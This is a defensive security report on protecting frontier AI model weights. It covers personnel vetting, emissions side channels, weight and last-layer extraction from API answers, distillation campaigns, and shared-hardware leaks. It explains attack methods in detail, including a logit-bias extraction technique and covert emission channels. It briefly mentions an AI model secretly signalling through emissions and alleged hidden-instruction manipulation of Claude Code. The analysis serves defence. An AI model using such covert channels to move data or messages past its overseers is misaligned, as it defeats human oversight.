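Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully use. It rescreens people early if they move to a more sensitive role or if monitoring raises a concern. Over ten years, the regular schedule includes about six rescreenings at the lowest level and nine at the highest, so the levels differ mostly in their interviews, monitoring and obligations.

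Several of these rules would have applied to Ding's conduct. SenL-3 limits second jobs, and he held or discussed senior positions at two other companies while working for Google. SenL-4 requires notice of travel, and he spent almost five months in China from October 2022. But he hid his other roles, and a disclosure rule stops a dishonest employee only if someone checks the answers.

A Red Zone is the hardened area for protected systems. Only SenL-5 staff may enter it without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Staffing two positions around the clock takes at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness, and escort duty requires more. The two-person rule therefore enlarges the group that the company has to trust most.

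The rule could also be hard to apply to researchers, because their terminals have to be in Red Zones too. Taken literally, it would require a custodian near any researcher below SenL-5 for the whole working day, unless the company gave researchers the highest level even if they never handle weights. Larger shared rooms would need fewer custodians, but each custodian would have more people to watch.

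### What a private employer cannot check

Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance. RAND explains that clearances focus on protecting national security information, while other federal vetting assesses whether someone is suitable for government work. A company can copy the questions on the clearance form, but it lacks many of the records and powers the government uses to check the answers.

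| | US government clearance | Private vetting |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | A deliberate lie on the form can be a federal crime | Usually grounds for refusal or dismissal |
| Records | Law enforcement and intelligence files, as well as public and commercial records | Public and commercial records, references, and what the applicant provides |
| Links to foreign intelligence | Investigators can consult intelligence agencies and allied governments | The employer normally has no access to such information |
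| Lie detector tests | Some agencies require them | Federal law bars most private employers from using them |
| Checks after approval | Automated checks and an updated form every five years | Company monitoring and rescreening every 13 to 18 months |

Government reviews can use data from social media and from terrorist and criminal watchlists, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the relevant federal statute. In April 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees the vetting of cleared contractors, ended periodic reinvestigations of them. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) still requires a new questionnaire every five years. Rescreening every 13 months is more frequent, but it can't reveal a connection that appears only in an intelligence file.

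### Employment law and foreign nationals

American law also limits what an employer may ask and do. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must get a person's written permission before obtaining a background report from an outside firm, and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars medical questions before a job offer and restricts them afterwards, so a private employer's form cannot simply repeat the government's questions about mental health. California voids most agreements that prevent people from working for a competitor, which could make some of SenL-5's post-employment restrictions unenforceable there. In the European Union, an employer may process criminal records only where the law specifically allows it.

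Discrimination law matters most for a workforce with many foreign nationals. Employers generally may not reject applicants because of their national origin. They also may not reject US citizens, refugees or many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law or government contract requires it. A company can still ask everyone in the same role about undisclosed employers, foreign funding and attempts to coerce them, and judge each person's answers individually.

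US government security clearances are normally open only to US citizens, so requiring them for every researcher would exclude many of the people who build frontier models. A requirement limited to the custodians of the weights would affect far fewer people.

Suspicion based on origin can also do damage without improving security. The Wire China describes a series of mostly failed prosecutions of American academics of Chinese origin under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ended in 2022. Law360 reports that even in Ding's case, the judge said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the espionage charges if another country had been involved. Employees who expect such treatment are less likely to tell the company that a foreign official has contacted them or threatened their family, which it needs to know.

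### Whether the government should take part

The main argument for government involvement is the threat from planted and coerced insiders. A company that wants to stop the most capable states needs to know whether an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service, and only a government is likely to have that information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at the two highest levels may be impossible without government help. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers, and one of their main open questions is whether private vetting is adequate.

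Critics can object that government vetting is slow. Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* reports a backlog of more than 725,000 federal investigations in June 2018, and says that cleared people then typically went five to ten years without another in-depth review. The government has since changed its methods, but a company that had to wait months for each hire would still struggle to compete for researchers. Government vetting would also give officials influence over whom a private company employs. A clearance also does not guarantee loyalty. Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents in 2013, was a cleared contractor.

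Information sharing might avoid some of these drawbacks. A company could vet its own staff and ask the government to check only the few dozen people who can copy weights or use the keys. This would need clear legal authority and a way for people to challenge mistakes, since a warning based on secret intelligence could end a career without the employee learning why. Without such an arrangement, a company has no good way to rule out a well-prepared plant among these people, and has to design its controls assuming that one of them may work for an attacker.

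## The emissions surface: radio, power, sound and light

An attacker without an insider at a company may still learn something about its computers by measuring their emissions from outside. No published experiment comes close to stealing a large model this way, but small secrets such as encryption keys are at more risk.

### Why computers leak, and the TEMPEST measures

A chip's power draw varies with the work it does because each transistor draws a pulse of current when it switches, and the data determines how many switch. The changing currents produce radio waves, and some of the variation travels back along the power cable. Electrical components vibrate and make faint sounds, and status lights and screens are visible to anyone with a line of sight to them.

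TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of these signals. Its measures fall under four headings:

- *Distance.* In open space, doubling the distance cuts the power of a radio signal to a quarter, so a guarded strip of land around a building is a defence in itself.
- *Shielding.* A closed metal box or room absorbs and reflects radio waves.
- *Filtered power.* Filters on the supply lines block the rapid fluctuations that carry information about the data.
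- *Separation.* "Red" equipment handles readable secrets and "black" equipment does not. Installers keep the two apart so that a signal from a red machine does not leak onto a black cable that leaves the building.

Thiergart and colleagues apply the same colours to whole areas. They want radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning designed into every Red Zone from the start, but have not decided which of the government's TEMPEST zones these areas should belong to.

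NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), which the SL5 draft cites, requires strong filtering of power lines only from 1 kilohertz upwards. A server that produces 50 tokens a second may change its power draw 50 times a second, well below that frequency. An observer on the supply line could therefore still learn when the model is busy, but nothing about individual weights.

### Experiments on neural networks

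Most attempts to recover weights from emissions use a method that cryptographers developed for stealing keys. The attacker records the signal while the chip processes known inputs, then works out which weight value best explains the recordings. The number of recordings needed roughly measures the attack's difficulty.

The BarraCUDA attack, presented in 2025, recovered weights from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots and cameras. It took about 15 million recordings over 10 days, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks. The attacker needed physical access, knowledge of the model's architecture and the ability to choose its inputs.

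TPUXtract, from North Carolina State University, recovered the architecture settings of models on Google's Edge TPU, another chip for small devices, but not their weights. These settings, such as the type and size of each layer, would help someone build a similar model. TPUXtract reported recovering them with 99.91 percent accuracy.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the work on weights to Tensor Cores, the circuits that NVIDIA's chips use for most AI calculations. It reports two experiments, one with a probe at the chip and one with an antenna up to a metre away.

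| Experiment | Device and model | Distance | Recordings | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, small image model | Probe near the chip | About 15 million | Some weights in early layers |
| Horvath and colleagues, probe | Jetson Orin Nano, two-layer image model | Probe at the exposed chip | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 in the first layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, antenna | RTX 4090, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters | 1 metre, through glass | 2 million | One of three targeted |

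The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average for the first experiment. Either would be a large improvement on BarraCUDA, although the newer chip ran at a higher speed. In one case, combining several signals that depended on the same weight reduced the number to about 10,000.

The antenna experiment is closer to what an outside attacker would face, but the researchers made the task much easier. In each of three parts of the model's first layer, they assumed they already knew seven weights and tried to find the eighth, which left 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They describe the attack as a proof of concept that is not yet practical. The antenna also picked up how many tokens the model generated, which is much easier to detect.

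### From one chip to a data centre

No published attack has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model in this way, even on a small device. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to investigate why. The simulated attacker received a noiseless signal and needed only to build a model about as accurate as the original.

| Target | Recordings needed without noise |
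|---|---|
| AES, a standard encryption method | Fewer than 10 |
| Image model with 8 layers | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, with 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, with 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

The number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights made little difference. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than 10 million recordings.

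One reason is that chips round most model values, so two slightly different weights can produce the same result and the attacker cannot tell them apart. Another is that a model discards information as it works, so the values in its later layers vary less from one input to the next and give the attacker less to compare. These were image models, so the figures do not transfer directly to language models. But the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, which suggests how far the attacker's problem might grow.

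A data centre adds several more obstacles:

- *Noise from other machines.* The number of recordings rises roughly in proportion to the noise. If 1,000 accelerators each added as much noise as the target, the 2 million recordings in the antenna experiment would become 2 billion. At 50 a second, collecting them would take about 15 months, and the company might replace the model before then.
- *Unknown inputs.* A serving machine processes requests from many customers together. The attacker may know his own request but not the others, which add more noise.
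- *Stacked memory.* The RTX 4090's memory chips sit on the circuit board around the processor. Data centre accelerators have memory stacked inside the chip package, with much shorter connections that should radiate less. They also sit under a metal cooling plate, whereas the Jetson Orin Nano's chip was exposed.
- *A divided model.* Large models are spread over several accelerators, so an attacker would need to measure all of them to recover the whole file.
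- *The analysis.* Horvath and colleagues estimate that finding one weight could mean testing up to 2<sup>44</sup> combinations, or about 18 trillion. For a trillion weights, a supercomputer testing a billion billion combinations a second would need almost seven months to compare them with a single recording, and the attack needs thousands.

Each of these obstacles could shrink. A sensor next to one machine picks up less noise from the others, and better analysis would reduce the number of combinations. A company that fine-tunes a public model may have only a small set of secret weights. Horvath and colleagues consider these a more realistic target, because the attacker can download the rest. For a frontier model whose weights are all secret, the obstacles together make theft through emissions very unlikely with any published method.

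### Why a key is an easier target

The AES simulation shows how much less work it takes to recover a key than to recover weights. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes, each with 256 possible values, so an attacker who can test each byte separately has to consider 8,192 possibilities instead of 2<sup>256</sup>. Encryption also scrambles data thoroughly, so a wrong guess at the key leads to a completely different prediction, whereas a slightly wrong weight gives almost the same prediction as the right one.

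Loading a model gives the attacker many chances to record the key in use. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so decrypting a 1 TB file under one key uses that key 62.5 billion times. However, the figure of fewer than 10 recordings comes from an ideal simulation. A server processor decrypts many blocks at once, in a few billionths of a second each, and an attacker would need far more recordings to separate the signal from everything else the machine is doing.

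An attacker who steals a decryption key also needs an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup or a discarded disk. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary of RAND's work by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes an attacker who instead steals a key that grants access to the system. That attacker would still have to get the weights file out past the egress limit.

The company can make a leaked key less useful by using a different key for each machine and each part of the file, and by replacing the keys often. The dedicated devices that hold master keys should also resist this kind of measurement. They may fit in a single rack, which is much easier to shield than a hall.

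Research ideas are also small enough to leak this way. Engineers have known since the 1980s that radio emissions from a display can reveal what is on it, so staff terminals need protection even if no weights ever reach them.

### Using emissions to send data out

Malicious code can also create a signal on purpose, for instance by varying a computer's workload in a pattern that a nearby receiver can read. Such a signal is much easier to detect from outside than an accidental leak, because the sender can strengthen and repeat it. It could carry data out of a network that has no outside connection.

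Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have demonstrated many such channels on ordinary computers. The table uses the highest rates they reported for four of these channels.

| Signal | Highest rate | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Radio waves from memory | 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds | 254 years |
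| Fluctuations on the computer's power line | 1,000 bits a second | 0.3 seconds | 254 years |
| Disk activity light | 4,000 bits a second | Less than 0.1 seconds | 63 years |

One machine is therefore no threat to a terabyte of weights, but an attacker who controls many could combine their signals. If all 240 serving machines of the invented company sent 1,000 bits a second, and a receiver could tell them apart, 1 TB would take just over a year. Thirteen machines would exceed RAND's SL4 limit of 5 percent of the weights per year. A company that counts only cables when setting its egress limit would miss this route. In practice, the receivers would have to be within a few metres, and signals from so many machines would interfere with each other.

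Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility that an advanced AI model could alter a machine's emissions to communicate secretly, but they cite no demonstration. Any sender, human or AI, must first run code on the machine, so strict control of software is the earlier defence. Removing or covering status lights is also cheap.

### What 100 decibels means

For machines in a Weight Enclave that process protected models, Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks that reduce signals by 100 decibels (dB) from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Every 10 dB divides a signal's power by ten. A reduction of 100 dB therefore divides it by ten billion:

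10<sup>100/10</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup> = 10,000,000,000

The table compares three levels of shielding. The third column gives the distance at which an unshielded signal would be as weak as a shielded one measured from a metre away. The last column gives the time the antenna experiment would take at each level, at 50 recordings a second. Without a shield, it would take 11 hours at that rate. The times in the column are upper limits, because they are calculated as if all the noise came from the attacker's receiver.

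| Shielding | Signal power divided by | Equivalent distance | Time to collect enough recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 | 10 metres | 46 days |
| 60 dB | 1 million | 1 kilometre | 1,270 years |
| 100 dB | 10 billion | 100 kilometres | 13 million years |

By this estimate, 60 dB would be enough to defeat the antenna attack. The other 40 dB are a margin for better receivers and for targets, such as keys, that take fewer recordings to recover. Thiergart and colleagues list the choice between the full 100 dB and a lower figure as an open question.

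The figure may also be stricter than its source. NSA gives a flat 100 dB for power-line filters and a separate chart for the enclosure. Low-frequency magnetic fields pass easily through thin metal, so buyers often accept less shielding at those frequencies. One purchase notice on BidNet Direct, a public procurement site, specifies a shielded room with only 55 dB of shielding against magnetic fields at 10 kilohertz, rising to 100 dB at 1 megahertz.

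The frequency range of shielding matters as much as its attenuation in decibels. Spectrum Control's *EMSEC Cabinets* specifies at least 60 dB of attenuation up to 1 gigahertz for standard cabinets, with stronger ones available on request. The RTX 4090 signal that Horvath and colleagues measured was at about 2.6 gigahertz, above that range. A company should check which frequencies its accelerators emit before it buys shielding.

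### Shielding in a crowded hall

A shield works only if it is closed, but an AI rack needs openings for air or coolant, power, network cables and technicians. Air can pass through a metal honeycomb whose holes are too narrow for radio waves, and optical fibre can pass through a metal tube that is also too narrow for them. Copper cables would carry signals through the shield, so each one needs a filter.

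*Cooling* is the most obvious conflict with shielding. ETS-Lindgren's *5260 Shielded Rack Enclosure (SRE)* (2026) advertises up to 100 dB of shielding at 10 gigahertz, with an optional fan tray and a load limit of 3,000 pounds (1.36 tonnes). NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, weighs about that much and draws about 120 kilowatts. Fans cannot realistically remove that much heat through a honeycomb vent, so coolant pipes would have to pass through the shield.

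*Cabling* is a problem because of the number of openings it needs, each of which is a place where the shield can fail. Another notice on BidNet Direct describes a shielded cabinet with openings for 20 fibre cables and 12 copper ones, and specifies up to 60 dB of shielding at 10 gigahertz. At one fibre cable per accelerator, a rack of 72 would need more than three times as many fibre openings.

*Maintenance* breaks the shield each time someone opens the door, and hardware in a large data centre fails every day. The door seals also wear out with use. UFGS's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a US military building specification, includes separate tests for whether a door sags and whether it closes properly. NSA expects an enclosure to maintain its performance for five years without major maintenance, and wants tests around the whole door frame, the air ducts, the filters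 and every accessible joint. The weakest result counts for the whole enclosure. Few data centre operators have the staff or equipment to repeat such tests on hundreds of racks.

Shielding the whole room avoids most of these conflicts, because technicians can open racks freely inside it and fewer cables cross the boundary. It doesn't protect against a receiver hidden in the room.

### Whether to require shielded racks

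One reason to require shielding is that SL5 is meant to stop attackers whose methods are years ahead of public research, which is itself improving quickly. Stealing data through emissions also leaves no trace in any log, so a company might never learn that it had underestimated the risk. Shielding works against unpublished methods as well as known ones, and against both accidental and deliberate signals.

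The argument against shielded racks is that they mostly stop attackers who are already in the room. Someone who can leave a receiver beside a server might also be able to open the server and attack its memory with equipment that costs under $1,000, or steal a drive. Against attackers outside the building, distance and a shielded room already provide most of the protection. Horvath and colleagues think metal shielding alone would solve leaks at a distance. Sealing racks also takes money and engineering time away from restricting software, vetting staff and reducing the number of copies, areas where attackers have succeeded many times.

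RAND places these measures high on its scale. At SL4, stored weights need protection only against eavesdropping and "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". Advanced measures, such as adding noise or random delays to hide the signal, first appear at SL5. RAND's experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that would greatly reduce productivity. A sealed rack that technicians can't open quickly could be one.

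On the published evidence, the case for putting every serving machine in a rack with 100 dB of shielding is weak, even at SL5. The case for shielding the devices that hold master keys is much stronger, because the keys are small, the devices are few and they produce little heat. A company aiming for SL5 should also shield the room and filter its power, since both are hard to add later. It can then measure what escapes from its own racks, search the hall regularly for hidden receivers, and leave enough space and floor strength to add shielded racks if the measurements or new research justify them. In a leased hall, where the company can't control what other tenants place behind the wall, it may need shielded racks from the start.

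## Indirect channels: answers, timing and shared hardware

Measuring emissions requires a sensor near the machine, but many indirect channels require only a customer account or a program running on the same hardware. An outsider could use these channels to gain four things.

| Gain | What it is worth | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | The attacker can run the model itself | Calculating the weights from many answers |
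| Facts about the architecture | Clues to the model's size and running costs, and help with other attacks | Answers, response times, shared hardware |
| An imitation | A cheaper model with some of the original's abilities | Training another model on the answers |
| Other users' data | What other customers asked and what the model told them | Response times, traffic patterns, leftover memory |

Reports often confuse the theft of weights with imitation. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) uses "model extraction attacks" as another name for distillation, which produces an imitation. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, uses "model extraction" for attempts to replicate a model's architecture and parameters. A company could protect its weights at SL5 and still face imitation if it sells its model's answers to the public, because an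 imitator needs only those answers.

### One layer for less than $20

The last layer of a language model turns a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The length of the hidden vector is the model's width. The layer itself is a grid of weights, or matrix, called W, with one row for each token and one column for each number in the hidden vector:

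scores = W × hidden vector

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. The largest version of Meta's first LLaMA model had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so each set of 32,000 scores depended on only 8,192 numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models from their answers.

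To see why this works, suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens. Each set of scores is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane because the scores are computed from only two numbers. Someone who collects enough points can see that they form a plane and infer that the width is two. The angle of the plane also reveals something about W.

The same reasoning applies to a real model. The researchers arranged the scores for many prompts as the columns of a matrix Q, which equals W × H, where W is the last layer and H contains the hidden vectors. The rank of Q, meaning its number of independent columns, cannot exceed the width and equals it with enough varied prompts. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the rank even when rounding has slightly altered the scores. It also produces a version of the last layer equal to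 W × G, where G is an unknown square matrix. The researchers cannot determine G from the answers, because a different last layer combined with different earlier layers could produce the same scores.

Commercial services did not give customers the full list of scores, but some returned the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These services also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The researchers could work out the full list by combining the two features. OpenAI gave them permission to test five models.

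| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers extracted the last layer of ada and babbage. Once they had aligned the extracted matrix with the real one, the typical error was less than 0.0007 for both models. Random weights gave an error of about 0.02 in their tests on open models. For three other models, they only estimated the cost of extracting the last layer, to keep those weights secure.

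An attacker cannot run the model with only its last layer, which in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4 percent of the total. The method recovers only this layer because the earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, whose outputs do not lie on a flat surface that can be measured in the same way. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers. Older methods had recovered whole networks, but only small ones with a simple kind of nonlinear step. Those methods also relied on tiny changes to the input, which are impractical when the input consists of whole tokens.

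OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Forbidding customers to use logit bias and log probabilities in the same request makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Withholding log probabilities does not stop it, but the most precise method without them needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the best method with them. All the methods in the paper need logit bias, so removing that feature, or replacing it with a list of banned tokens, would stop them.

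Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness in 2024. A later theoretical paper, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), studies a broader class of models in which a small amount of information about the text so far determines the probabilities of everything that could follow. It gives an efficient method for learning to reproduce those probabilities. This method would copy the model's behaviour rather than recover a transformer's weights.

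The width is still useful to a rival because it usually rises with the total number of parameters. Knowing the architecture also helps attackers who use other channels. The BarraCUDA attack on the Jetson Nano, for example, required it. But many developers of open models publish such facts, and a company that keeps them secret would not lose much if they leaked, so protecting them justifies only inexpensive precautions.

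### Imitation by the million

AI companies routinely distil their own models by training smaller, cheaper ones on the original models' answers. A model trained to imitate another has its own weights and often a different architecture, and its developer still has to pay for the hardware to train it. It may also lack the original's safeguards against misuse.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It made a larger accusation in a June letter to two US senators, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

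| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic coding and use of software tools |
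| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Not specified in the report of the letter |

Anthropic said Alibaba's campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in total, or about 26 each. An honest programmer could easily send that many in a day, so a single account's volume is very weak evidence of fraud.

Anthropic says it identified the three companies named in its February post from internet addresses, payment and timing patterns, and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies in the industry had observed the same activity. The post gives totals and methods but not the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When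 Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Other American developers made similar claims. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and collect their outputs. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

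### The warning from three US agencies

The US government had adopted the companies' complaint by spring. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a warning in April. On 22 July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory. The details below come from CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

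| Company | Period | American models | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Organised campaigns to produce training data |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | 18 models, including Fable 5 | Millions of queries, used to train Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Distillation to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | No dates reported | Claude Code, among others | Collection of reasoning and training data, and attempts to manipulate the tool with hidden instructions |
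| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | None named in the press accounts | Copying of reasoning and coding abilities |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Collection of billions of tokens |

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it acquired through distillation. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it, according to CyberScoop.

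The advisory adds three government agencies to the accusers, and it adds StepFun and Z.AI to the companies Anthropic had named. It is less clear how much independent evidence it adds. The American developers hold the logs of their own services, so at least part of the agencies' information probably came from the companies that had already complained.

### Replies from China

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July the foreign ministry had attributed China's AI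 progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*).

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied more specifically to Kratsios. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as pointing out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 followed on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

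Fifteen days is too short to train such a model from scratch, but developers add many skills in a much shorter final stage of training. Moonshot may also have had more than 15 days. Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled access to its Fable and Mythos models worldwide after the US government restricted them on 12 June, so some customers must have been using a Fable model before July. Xian's reply also doesn't address the 17 other models in the advisory.

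Shen also reports that several AI experts called the accusations political or reckless. They noted that nobody had published evidence and that copyright does not cover a model's output. Whether or not distillation is theft, Anthropic's terms of service prohibit it, and a company can close accounts that break its terms without proving that anyone stole intellectual property.

### How much ability the answers carry

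The number of exchanges measures how much a company copied, but not how much the copying improved its model. Anthropic says that the Chinese developers' apparently rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The developers' defenders point to technical innovations in models such as Kimi K3. Both could be right, since a developer can design a better model and also train it on answers from another company's model.

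Published experiments give mixed evidence on how well a model can be copied by training on its answers. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had mostly learned its style and improved little on tasks that were rare in the copied answers.

DeepSeek's work from January 2025 shows a much larger effect. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger R1 model, many of which included the full reasoning. The trained model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition. A model of the same size scored 47 percent when DeepSeek instead gave it extensive practice on problems with automatic feedback. DeepSeek had all of R1's reasoning because R1 was its own model, whereas an outsider usually gets only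 the answer or a summary.

Much of the gap between these results is probably explained by the strength of the student model, whether the examples include reasoning, and whether they concentrate on a few skills. The campaigns Anthropic described were more like DeepSeek's experiment, because they concentrated on a few valuable skills and tried to obtain reasoning. Even 3.4 million exchanges is four times as many examples as DeepSeek used, although many of the exchanges were probably unsuitable for training.

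Counting exchanges can also be misleading because not all of them provide text to copy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. A developer can use such grades to improve its own model's answers through trial and error, so each of the 150,000 exchanges in DeepSeek's campaign may have been worth more than an exchange in a larger campaign.

Distillation therefore probably transfers substantial ability in the skills it targets. It does not supply the broad knowledge a model acquires in early training, and the imitator still needs a strong model of its own to start from. Only the accused companies could measure the effect exactly, by training the same model with and without the copied answers.

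### Shared hardware and encrypted traffic

Someone who runs a program on the same machine as a model, or who can observe the network, can learn things that never appear in the model's answers. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish a remote customer from an attacker who runs a program on the model's machine and can observe or disturb the hardware. They consider this second kind of access common in public clouds, where providers place several customers' work on one machine.

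| Channel | Secrecy of the weights | Integrity of the weights | Users' privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt cache | Safe, though timing may reveal architecture | Safe | Threatened |
| Shared processor cache | Mostly safe, though layer sizes and keys may leak | Safe | Sometimes threatened |
| Patterns in encrypted traffic | Safe | Safe | Threatened |
| Uncleared accelerator memory | Fragments may leak | Safe | Threatened |
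| Memory faults caused by a neighbour | Threatened only if the fault defeats memory protection | Threatened | Threatened only if the fault defeats memory protection |

A *prompt cache* stores the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt, so the server can answer faster when another prompt begins the same way. If customers share the cache, a customer can infer from an unusually fast answer that someone else recently sent the same opening text. Gu and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial services in 2024 and found seven providers whose customers shared a cache. The timing also suggested which type of transformer one of OpenAI's models used, which OpenAI had not published. Several providers changed their services after the researchers told them. Giving each customer a separate cache removes the leak, but the provider then has to repeat some calculations.

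A processor cache is a small, fast memory inside the chip, and a program can often tell from its own delays which parts of the cache another program on the same chip has been using. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server recovered the sizes of all a model's hidden layers. An accelerator's timing reveals the shape of the model but very little about individual weights, because the accelerator normally performs the same sequence of memory reads and multiplications whatever the weights' values are. Encryption software can be more vulnerable if the memory locations it reads depend on the key, which is one more reason to keep keys in separate hardware.

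*Encrypted traffic* can reveal the subject of a conversation because encryption hides the content of a message but not its size or timing. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it. Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University showed in 2024 that packet sizes could reveal the length of each token. They used a language model trained to guess the text from those lengths, and reconstructed 29 percent of the answers and inferred the topic of 55 percent.

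In 2025 Microsoft researchers described a related attack called Whisper Leak, which identifies whether a conversation is about a chosen subject. They tested it on 28 models, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the subject. For many of the models, it could identify 5 to 20 percent of the relevant conversations without any false alarms. This is a serious risk for someone asking about a banned political topic over a network their government monitors. Providers can add random padding to each packet, which uses some extra data, or send several tokens together, which makes the display slightly less smooth. Several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, added padding after learning of the attack.

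LeftoverLocals exploits accelerator memory that isn't cleared between programs. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found the weakness in accelerators from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not in NVIDIA's. On one AMD card, another program on the same card could collect about 181 megabytes of leftover data for each question to a model with 7 billion parameters, which was enough to reconstruct the answer with high accuracy.

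Weights pass through the same memory only in small pieces. Rebuilding a file from those pieces would be much harder than reading an answer, because the attacker would have to work out which data were weights and where each piece belonged. The flaw therefore mainly threatens privacy. Clearing the memory between customers takes little time.

*Memory faults* threaten the weights by changing them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Reading one row of cells very rapidly can disturb the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for a decade before GPUHammer showed in 2025 that it could also affect an NVIDIA accelerator.

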